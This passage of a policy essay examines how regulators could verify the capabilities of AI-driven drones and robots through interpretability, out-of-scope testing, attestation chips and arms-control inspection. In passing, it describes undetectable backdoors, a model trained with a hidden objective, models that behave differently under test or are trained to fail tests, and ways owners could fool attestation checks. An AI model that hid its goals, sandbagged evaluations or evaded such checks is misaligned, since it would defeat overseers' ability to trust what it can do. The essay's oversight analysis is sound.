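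Robots that run on transformers are even further from being verified. The competition's vision transformers had at most 76,000 parameters, about one forty-thousandth of a 3-billion-parameter robot model. For these networks, one tool reported proofs for all 200 problems and the next best for 123. The designers had removed most of the false statements from this set, so a tool that wrongly reported proofs would seldom be caught. Even the competition's winner gave one wrong answer in the main track, and another tool gave 94. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that others can check.

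Text input makes verification harder. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with their length, and that a checker that can only query the model may have to try exponentially many. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 ten-token instructions. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes proofs about the next word from GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. These proofs cover small changes around single inputs. At one size of change, the success rate in tests fell from 54 to 40 percent when the method used a safety margin wide enough to eliminate false proofs.

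### What researchers have read from inside large models

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study a network's internal activity to try to work out what the network is computing. A single unit is usually hard to interpret because it responds to many unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second network to rewrite the activity as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They label each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it.

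In March 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic used this approach on Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of its language models. When the model had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, they found features for Texas that led to the answer, Austin. When it wrote rhyming verse, features for a possible rhyme were active before it began the line. They reported that the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is impressive for such a large network, but the method explains how the model handled particular prompts and does not produce a list of everything the model can do.

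Access to a model's weights and training data can still help a great deal. In another 2025 experiment, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to look for anything concerning about it. The three teams with this access found the objective, but the fourth, which could only question the model, did not. A licence inspector would have a harder job, because the model might have several undeclared abilities or none, so the inspector would not know when to stop looking.

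The labels on features can also mislead. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, paraphrased sentences for five openly available language models with up to about 2 billion parameters, and compared the 20 most active features before and after. In the worst layer, replacing one word with a synonym left about 8 to 17 of the 20 unchanged, depending on the model and method. When another model rephrased the whole sentence, about 2 to 11 remained. In one example, a small change in wording replaced the main features for a sentence about cultivating a pathogen with features about workplace culture, so an inspector who relied on them would have let the request through.

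Part of this instability comes from the language models themselves. GPT-2 predicted a different next word after 21 percent of the one-word changes, so its features could be expected to change too. Ladner and Althoff also retrained one of GPT-2's feature networks to match the model more closely, which reduced the proven limit on its error by about 90 percent. Even then, only two or three of the 20 features were guaranteed to survive a paraphrase. They worked on one layer at a time because the verification tools could not yet handle a whole model.

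Fujimoto and Benz judge that interpretability does not yet provide conclusive evidence acceptable to AI experts everywhere. This is a serious problem for inspections between rival states, because if two teams of experts interpret the same features differently, neither government has a reason to accept the other's interpretation.

Software inspection may never be able to rule out backdoors. In 2022, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a developer can hide a backdoor in certain simple kinds of network that no efficient method could detect, even with access to the weights and training data. The proof does not cover ordinary trained detectors like the one in the example drone. But if the assumptions are right, no efficient method can find every backdoor in every network.

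### Small, closed and fully documented models

An engineer could fairly object that most of this concerns large models, and that inspectors can understand a small, closed and fully documented one well enough. The collision-avoidance networks are a good example. They take in five numbers about the positions and movements of two aircraft and choose among five pieces of advice. An inspector could divide each input into 50 steps and try every combination:

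50^5 = 312.5 million combinations

At a million per second, this takes about five minutes, and formal proofs can cover the gaps between the steps. The network receives no images, so retraining could not make it find people unless someone also changed its inputs. Inspection can establish this network's scope under almost any definition. The same is true of many small controllers, such as one that keeps an aircraft level using a few motion-sensor readings.

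The objection holds only partly for the example drone's detector. If the definition of scope excludes retraining, the inspector can read the code, confirm that the detector has eight outputs, check that the labels are accurate, and be fairly confident that the installed detector does not report people. A hidden backdoor is still possible, though perhaps unlikely. If the definition allows retraining with a few thousand pictures, inspection can't rule out that the drone could find people, and the Berkeley experiment gives reason to suspect that it could.

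A robot foundation model meets none of the conditions. It has billions of weights and accepts new instructions, and its developer may have trained it on more web material than anyone has reviewed.

A system can be easy to inspect without being narrow. If a warehouse robot switches between forty small networks, an inspector can check each network and list all forty tasks. A robot with one foundation model might do fewer things reliably, but an inspector couldn't tell when the list of its tasks was complete. An official who wants to know what a licensed robot can do might reasonably prefer the one with forty networks.

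### Undeclared connections in Unitree robots

Inspection works best on functions that somebody wrote into the code, as security studies of robots from the Chinese maker Unitree show. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, examined the G1, a humanoid robot, by analysing its program files and recording the data it sent. During ten minutes in September 2025, the robot sent data to outside servers every 300 seconds without notifying its operator. Each transmission was about 4.5 KB and covered the battery, orientation, the force and temperature at every joint, and which services were switched on. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025), the full report behind that brief, places the servers in China.

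It is less clear whether the robot also sent sound or pictures. Its microphones and cameras supplied data to onboard programs, but Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues could not confirm that any of it left the robot. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a later survey, nevertheless lists repeated audio capture to distant servers among the reported findings. The brief also gives a data rate of about one megabit per second to one server. At that rate, almost 39 MB would be sent in 300 seconds, thousands of times more than a single report, and the brief does not explain the difference.

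The survey describes a separate finding that the Go1, an older Unitree robot dog, had remote access that could let an outsider use it for surveillance without logging in. Either discovery could well change an official's decision about a robot that patrols a public building.

Alias Robotics, the company behind the G1 assessment, has an interest in finding problems because it develops security software for robots, including the kind of AI security tool the brief recommends. But two of the three researchers who wrote the brief were independent of the company. The brief also calls the G1's security design the most mature its authors had seen in a commercial robot, and they informed Unitree before publishing.

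In both robots, the undeclared function involved a connection to the outside. A program has to contain instructions for such a connection, and the data has to pass through a network where someone can record it. An ability to recognise people may leave neither trace, because it can be spread across millions of a model's weights and produce no output until someone adds an output for it. Recording network traffic for ten minutes would also not reveal a connection that the robot opens once a month.

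### Why makers and militaries keep code and weights secret

The researchers who studied the G1 did not have the maker's source code. An official inspector would normally expect better access, but companies have good commercial reasons to refuse it. Training data and weights can be the most expensive part of a product, and anyone with a copy of the weights can use them without paying. An attacker with the source code can also find flaws more easily before the company has fixed them.

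Militaries have more to lose from disclosure. An enemy with the example drone's weights could run the detector on an ordinary computer and try thousands of camouflage patterns until it failed to detect a tank, without risking any vehicles. The training records would show which vehicles the military had good pictures of, and perhaps how it had obtained those pictures. Formal verification and interpretability both require access to the weights, so an inspector using either method would need what the military most wants to protect.

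Hickey describes this conflict using the work of Vaynman and Volpe, who study arms control. They ask how easily an outsider can tell a technology's civilian uses from its military ones, and how widely both sectors have built it into their equipment. Inspections are more likely to reveal military weaknesses when a technology is widespread, as drones are. A technology is hardest to monitor when it is widespread and its uses are hard to tell apart. Hickey thinks foundation models generally fit this description, although their uses are easier to tell apart in some cases than in others.

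Secrecy is a smaller problem within one country. A military can demand the code and weights in its contract with the maker, and American export officials can require any relevant documents about a sale. But the maker may have bought its detector or foundation model from another company and never received the training records. Export law may also restrict inspections across borders. If weights count as technical data, as the National Law Review article suggests they may, an American company could need permission to show them to a foreign inspector.

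As a compromise, the inspector could work on the maker's premises and leave with only a few agreed answers, such as "eight outputs", "no text input" and "no undeclared connections", so the weights would never leave the building. But the inspector would have to trust the computer the maker provided, and other governments would have to trust the inspector without being able to repeat the work.

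## Testing beyond the declared task and checking systems after licensing

An inspector who can't determine a network's abilities from its weights can still run an out-of-scope test, which means trying to make the machine do things its licence doesn't mention. Neither American export rules nor Directive 3000.09 requires this test, so it remains a proposal, although researchers already use most of its steps on language models and robots.

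### Sampling undeclared tasks

The tester starts by listing undeclared tasks that would have changed the licensing decision. For the example drone, the list might cover ten abilities, including finding people, striking without confirmation and passing targets to other drones. An ability can depend on the conditions. For example, a person who stands out on cold grass at night may not show up against warm rock in the afternoon. Testing all ten abilities on five kinds of terrain, at four distances and at two times of day makes 400 tasks.

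Few governments would pay for 400 tests, so the tester draws a random sample of the tasks. The tester keeps the sample secret because a maker who knew it could prepare the drone to fail those tasks. For each task, the tester decides what counts as success, such as finding eight out of ten people, and then tries to get the drone to do the task. It makes sense to start with easy changes, such as a different setting or a new text label. If those fail, the tester can load weights that anyone can download, and finally retrain the detector, up to an agreed limit of data and working time. The tester records which change worked and how much data, time and expertise it took.

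Suppose the tester samples 60 of the 400 tasks and the drone fails every one. The calculation for error-free vehicle trials applies here too:

1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

We can therefore be 95 percent confident that the drone can do at most about 5 percent of the listed tasks, or roughly 20 of the 400. This bound doesn't cover tasks that aren't on the list. If nobody thought to include reading number plates, the drone might read them well, and testing the other 340 tasks would not reveal it. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, a proposal for tamper-proof AI chips, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) expect that an exhaustive list of worrying capabilities will be hard to write in advance.

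The bound also applies only to the share of listed tasks the drone can do and doesn't measure how harmful those tasks are. If the drone can do only one of the 400 tasks on the list, a sample of 60 has a 15 percent chance of including it. That task could be finding people at close range at night. A careful tester would therefore test all of the most harmful tasks and sample only from the rest.

A failed attempt may also mean that the tester didn't try hard enough. If the tester's methods bring out only half the abilities that a determined owner could, the bound doubles to nearly 10 percent.

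### How much effort is reasonable

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests that testers match the effort of a motivated bad actor, who might retrain a model, vary its instructions or give it more computing time. Further improvement is always possible, so there is no natural stopping point. Trying harder than any attacker would be safer, but the paper considers this probably too conservative and leaves the right amount of effort as an open question. For the example drone, the answer depends on whether the likely attacker is a thief with a laptop, who can change a setting, or an army with a workshop, which can collect thermal pictures for months.

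A language model's test results can depend heavily on how many tokens it is allowed to use. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on cybersecurity tasks with different token limits. With 2.5 million tokens per task, one recent model succeeded 80 percent of the time on tasks that would take a skilled person about 40 minutes. With 50 million, it achieved the same success rate on tasks that would take about four hours. Around 8 percent of the tasks could be solved only with 10 million tokens or more. If a model's score is still rising when the tester stops, AISI treats the score as a lower bound on the model's capability.

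The underlying study, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), covers up to 12 models and seven sets of tasks. The researchers let models submit answers repeatedly. In one condition, they told the model only that its answer had been saved, and in the other they told it whether the answer was correct. Feedback on correctness helped most on expert questions and software repairs. Larger token limits helped much less on medical questions, where every model's score levelled off within its usual limit. The methods were deliberately simple, so a tester who adapted them to each task might get higher scores.

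These results don't transfer directly to drones. The example drone's original detector produces one set of scores per picture, and waiting longer doesn't improve them. A language model on the same computer could use extra tokens, but at the nine tokens per second that Wu and colleagues measured for a model with 7 billion parameters, generating a million would take about 31 hours. Token limits therefore matter more for a model that plans the mission before take-off, or for a larger one on the ground that controls the drone by radio. Some models also behave differently when they detect a test.

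### Conversion cost

Retraining is the more important kind of effort for the detector and for robot foundation models. Officials can use the record of what each successful change took to measure conversion effort, meaning how much work it takes to get an undeclared ability out of a system. The table uses invented figures to show what such a record might look like for two versions of the example drone.

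| Undeclared task | Original eight-class detector | Detector that accepts any text label |
|---|---|---|
| Find people, missing many | 800 labelled thermal pictures, two days, an experienced engineer | One new label, ten minutes, anyone with access to the files |
| Find eight people out of ten | 4,000 pictures, six days, the same engineer | 500 pictures, one day, the same engineer |
| Strike without confirmation | One changed line in a settings file | One changed line in a settings file |
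| Fly to a place described in a sentence | No success within the limit of ten days | No success within the limit of ten days |

If officials were told only that both drones "can find people", they would not know that one takes ten minutes to convert and the other takes six days. Knowing those times, they could refuse the first drone and license the second, or require the maker to move the confirmation step into hardware on both.

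Similarly, Hickey's work on converting civilian AI to military use treats the time a conversion takes as part of its difficulty. The longer it takes, the more likely another state can tell civilian from military deployment. If converting a licensed drone takes six days and an experienced engineer, officials get little warning, but a thief who has only the drone cannot convert it.

The best recent measurements come from robot arms. In *How Many Demonstrations Does a VLA Need?*, Chand and Villa Floran (2026) retrained six robot foundation models on four sets of simulated tasks, using different numbers of demonstrations. On one set of ten tasks, five of the six models reached success rates of 97 to 99 percent after training on all 432 demonstrations. With only 50 demonstrations, about five per task, the same five models' rates ranged from 31 to 94 percent. A tester who used only 50 might have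 recorded the weakest of these models as unable to do most of the tasks, though an owner with all 432 could have raised its success rate to at least 97 percent.

A model's performance before retraining did not predict how much data it needed to learn something new. Nvidia's GR00T N1.5 needed less data than its two successors on three of the four sets, even though the successors reportedly perform better without retraining. Two models from Physical Intelligence, π0 and π0.5, share an architecture and differ mainly in their earlier training. On the ten tasks, π0.5 succeeded 75 percent of the time after 25 demonstrations, while π0 succeeded 63 percent of the time after 50. An inspector who compared only their architectures would have had no reason to expect this difference.

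Chand and Villa Floran also froze the part of each model that handles pictures and language and retrained only the part that produces movements. On the longest tasks, π0.5 fell from 98 to 47 percent, while the three newest GR00T models changed by at most six points. A maker could put the frozen part in permanent memory to make conversion more expensive, but this would work much better for some models than for others. The causes of these differences are uncertain because the models differ in several ways, and all the tests were simulated.

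Developers' own figures suggest that conversion can take little data on real robots too. Google DeepMind (2025) claims that a model small enough to run on a robot can learn new tasks from 50 to 100 demonstrations. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* claims that the newer version can adapt to a completely new robot with fewer than 200 examples. Harder tasks take more data. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes retraining on four difficult jobs, such as refilling a printer, with an average of nine hours of data per job in the setting that used less data. More data helped every model in the comparison.

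*One-shot Human Video-Guided Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) presents a method for adapting a robot to a new task using a single video of a person doing it, without demonstrations on the robot or further optimisation. If such methods become reliable, some robots will become easier to convert to other tasks even though nobody has modified them. Out-of-scope test results should therefore be dated and should probably expire.

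### Whether the drone in the field is the one tested

An out-of-scope test examines one or a few drones, while the licence may cover thousands. Officials therefore also have to find out whether each drone in the field still has the software that the tester examined.

Attestation, a chip's cryptographic proof of which program it is running, can answer part of this. It works in four steps:

1. After the test, the tester runs the approved software, including the weights, through a hash function. This turns files of any size into a short number, usually of 256 bits. Changing a single weight gives a completely different number, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second set of files with the same one.
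2. When the drone starts up, a small program in permanent memory computes the hash of the next program before running it. That program does the same for the one after it, and so on until the detector loads. A protected chip combines each new hash with its existing record, so later software can add to the record but can't erase it.
3. The verifier sends the drone a random number. The chip puts it together with the record and signs both with a secret key that never leaves the chip. The random number prevents the owner from replaying an old report.
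4. The verifier checks the signature with the matching public key and compares the record with the hash of the approved software.

If the two match, the 50 MB of weights on the drone are the same ones the tester examined. The verifier doesn't need a copy of the weights to make this comparison, so attestation is easier to accept than a full software inspection.

A match does not show what the software can do. A drone with a general model passes as easily as one with a narrow detector if someone approved the model. The check also covers only what the start-up programs hash. If they skip the mission file or the list of labels, the owner can add "person" to it and still produce a valid report. An intruder who exploits a flaw after start-up may also leave the record unchanged.

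The verifier must also confirm that the chip producing the report is the one controlling the drone. An owner could keep an approved computer on a workbench to answer the verifier's requests while a different computer flies the aircraft. The maker can make this harder by designing the motors and firing circuit to accept commands only from the approved chip, but an owner who can solder may be able to replace those parts too.

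### Updates and new reviews

Honest owners change software too, and they can send the changes quickly. A radio link that carries half a megabit per second can deliver a new 50 MB detector in about 13 minutes. The 514 bytes that add a ninth class to the old detector would take less than a hundredth of a second.

The RAND proposal by Vermeer and colleagues to allow updates only at authorised, wired charging stations would close the radio route. They expect that robots would get regular and urgent security fixes whenever they charged, that a faulty update could not disrupt a robot mid-job, and that outsiders would have fewer chances to insert malicious code. A wired station would also suit attestation, since the drone could deliver a signed report each time it charged.

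Because the owner runs the station, officials would need a further safeguard, such as a drone that rejects any update not digitally signed by both the maker and the licensing authority. That would give officials control over new weights, as long as the owner couldn't replace the chip that checks the signatures. But it would leave a foreign army waiting for another government's approval before it could fix a detector that enemy camouflage had defeated. Many buyers would refuse such terms. The Pentagon, which wants its engineers to reprogram AI-equipped weapons quickly, would object too if the second signature took weeks.

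Officials could reduce the delay by reviewing only changes that can affect scope. The table shows one way to separate these from other changes. This division is not law anywhere, though the American legal review of modified weapons is a partial precedent.

| Change to the example drone | Reasonable response |
|---|---|
| Security fix that leaves the weights, labels and accepted commands alone | Add the new hash to the approved list |
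| Retrained weights for the same eight classes | Repeat the vehicle trial and the gravest out-of-scope tasks |
| A new class, text label or kind of instruction | Run a new out-of-scope test and decide on the licence again |
| Any change to the confirmation step or to the commands the radio accepts | Run a new out-of-scope test and decide on the licence again |
| A different camera, more memory or a faster computer | Inspect the hardware again and repeat the out-of-scope test |

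Retrained weights are the hardest case, because the maker may send them every month and the system looks the same from outside. An automatic test on a stored set of pictures could catch crude changes, such as a vehicle class that now responds to people. It would be less likely to catch an improvement in how the network's earlier layers represent people if its eight scores stayed the same. Testers would have to try retraining the network to detect that kind of change.

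If officials compare each version only with the one before it, twenty minor updates could add up to a drone that they would never have approved in one step. They should compare each version with the one that went through the full test.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

Petrie and colleagues propose building attestation and control into the AI chip, using a technology they call flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG. They published the proposal in April 2025 in a series of reports commissioned by ARIA, a British government research funder. A sealed enclosure would hold the AI chip, its memory and a second chip, the guarantee processor. All data entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through this processor, which could sign claims such as "this model took less than a stated amount of computation to train" without revealing anything else. If someone tried to open the enclosure,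 it would erase the signing key and could also destroy the AI chip by blowing tiny fuses.

The processor could either just verify claims about what the owner does or enforce rules by blocking forbidden work. If it only verified, the owner could do anything but could not hide it from whoever checks the claims. Petrie and colleagues also suggest that it could block the chip unless the owner regularly installs a firmware update, for example every three months. That is manageable in a data centre, but a drone that had spent two years in a depot would not start until someone updated it.

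In the third report, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest that states could use the technology to prove to each other that their drones require a human in the loop or respect certain laws of war. In the example drone, the guarantee processor might sign a statement that the confirmation step is on. If it also enforced that step, it could block any firing command that lacked the operator's signature.

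They call this idea "still quite speculative" and raise most of the serious objections themselves. In a verification-only design, the owner could stop verifying and break the commitment at any time. They think this arrangement could still be stable if both sides wanted it and each could respond in kind. Enforcement would give stronger guarantees, but only if the owner couldn't swap the restricted chip for an ordinary one when war broke out. Another state would need a way to check that the chip was properly built in without learning too much about the rest of the weapon. How to translate an arms-control promise into rules that a chip can check is also an open question. A chip can hardly detect whether it is controlling a drone at all, let alone whether the drone is delivering packages or dropping bombs.

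Small drones pose another problem because Aarne and Petrie aim the scheme at the most powerful AI chips and accept that small amounts of computing power will remain outside it. The example drone's computer is far less powerful than a data-centre chip, and its detector could run on something much smaller. A state that wanted to avoid the guarantee could use any of many unregulated chips.

The reports are more useful on how to check large numbers of devices. As one safeguard among several, Aarne and Petrie would have inspectors take a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand, and test and image them in detail. If someone had slipped in 1,000 compromised devices, the chance of catching at least one would be:

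1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 63 percent

With only 100 compromised devices, it falls to about 10 percent. Inspectors could do the same with drones as they leave the factory, but they would not detect changes made after delivery.

flexHEG is a research proposal with acknowledged, unsolved engineering problems. It might eventually help two governments that already want to reassure each other about large military computers, but a licensing office can use very little of it on a cheap drone today.

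### What arms inspectors could count

Arms-control inspectors have long checked other states' weapons on site, but mostly for things they could count or measure. Under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, inspectors could visit a base and compare its missiles and warheads with the declared numbers. The treaty expired in February 2026. Fujimoto and Benz attribute the success of nuclear verification to physical measurements that trained experts can check independently against objective standards. Even two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside differed in their neutron emissions.

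*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) says that nuclear inspectors can tell civilian power production from weapons work partly by measuring how enriched the uranium is. In an AI data centre, inspectors would find no physical trace that separates permitted computation from prohibited computation. Drones are easier to inspect in one respect, because inspectors can count airframes, warheads and cameras. But a count of 500 drones that recognise vehicles may be wrong an hour later if the owner loads new weights. Building more missiles, by contrast, takes factories and months, which gives the other side time to notice.

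On-site inspection has also been uneven where governments disliked the intrusion. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows "challenge inspections" of suspicious sites, but that no state had ever used them. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification, and states have violated it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates inspections of military factories as technically feasible within two to four years, but expects lack of political will and loss of privacy to be major barriers. It also suggests monitoring the production and distribution of robots, mainly as an early warning of automation. For drones, this would give a count of the machines, which would help judge the size of a force but not what each machine can do.

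In the Blue Lantern programme, the State Department checks some commercial arms exports before licensing, before shipment and after delivery. Officials verify that the deal is legitimate and that the buyer is keeping to the terms on use, transfer and security. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes the programme as a precedent for tracking AI chips. A visit after delivery could establish that the example drones are still with the right army. If the drones supported attestation, the official could also check their software during the same visit by sending each one a random number and collecting a signed report.

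Wasil and colleagues also recommend interviews with staff and protection for whistleblowers. Both could be especially valuable for checking software, because retraining a detector leaves no physical mark on the drone, but someone has to collect and label the pictures. In a small military workshop, however, perhaps three people would know about the retraining, and they may have little reason to talk to a foreign inspector.

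### Cost, numbers and secrecy

An out-of-scope test is expensive, but a licensing office needs only one per design, not one per machine. If two engineers each spend three days on each of 60 tasks, the test takes 360 days of work, or $360,000 at $1,000 a day. The real figure would probably be lower, since a detector retrained to find people can be reused for every task that involves finding them. The test would add less than 2 percent to the price of an order of 5,000 drones at $4,000 each, but for an order of 50 it would cost more than the drones. Small makers would have a strong case for a shorter test, or for sharing results when several of them use the same detector.

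Identity checks have to be done on individual machines. Attestation takes seconds per drone if the hardware supports it. Otherwise, an inspector has to open drones and copy their memory. If 1 percent of 5,000 drones have been altered, the inspector would need to examine about 290, chosen at random, to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one altered drone. This works only if the owner presents the drones the inspector picks, and in a war many will be missing for reasons nobody can check. Checking civilian robots would be even harder because there is no single owner to visit.

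Secrecy hinders testing less than it hinders software inspection, but it is still a problem. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues observe in the workshop proceedings *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that states often resist security agreements that require much transparency about their capabilities. A tester who only changes settings, labels and instructions can work on a locked machine, but one who retrains the detector normally needs its weights. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a guarantee processor could run an agreed test inside its enclosure and release only the score. They also warn that making such tests hold up against a developer who has trained a model to do badly in them is a very difficult open problem.

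The test results are also sensitive. A thief, or an enemy who captured the drone, could use a full record of what each conversion required to work out which changes to try first and how many pictures to collect. The licensing authority could publish the task list and the number of failures and keep the rest confidential. That might satisfy a domestic regulator, but a rival government would want to choose the tasks and watch the attempts, and the drone's owner would be reluctant to let a rival's engineers spend weeks looking for the best way to modify it.
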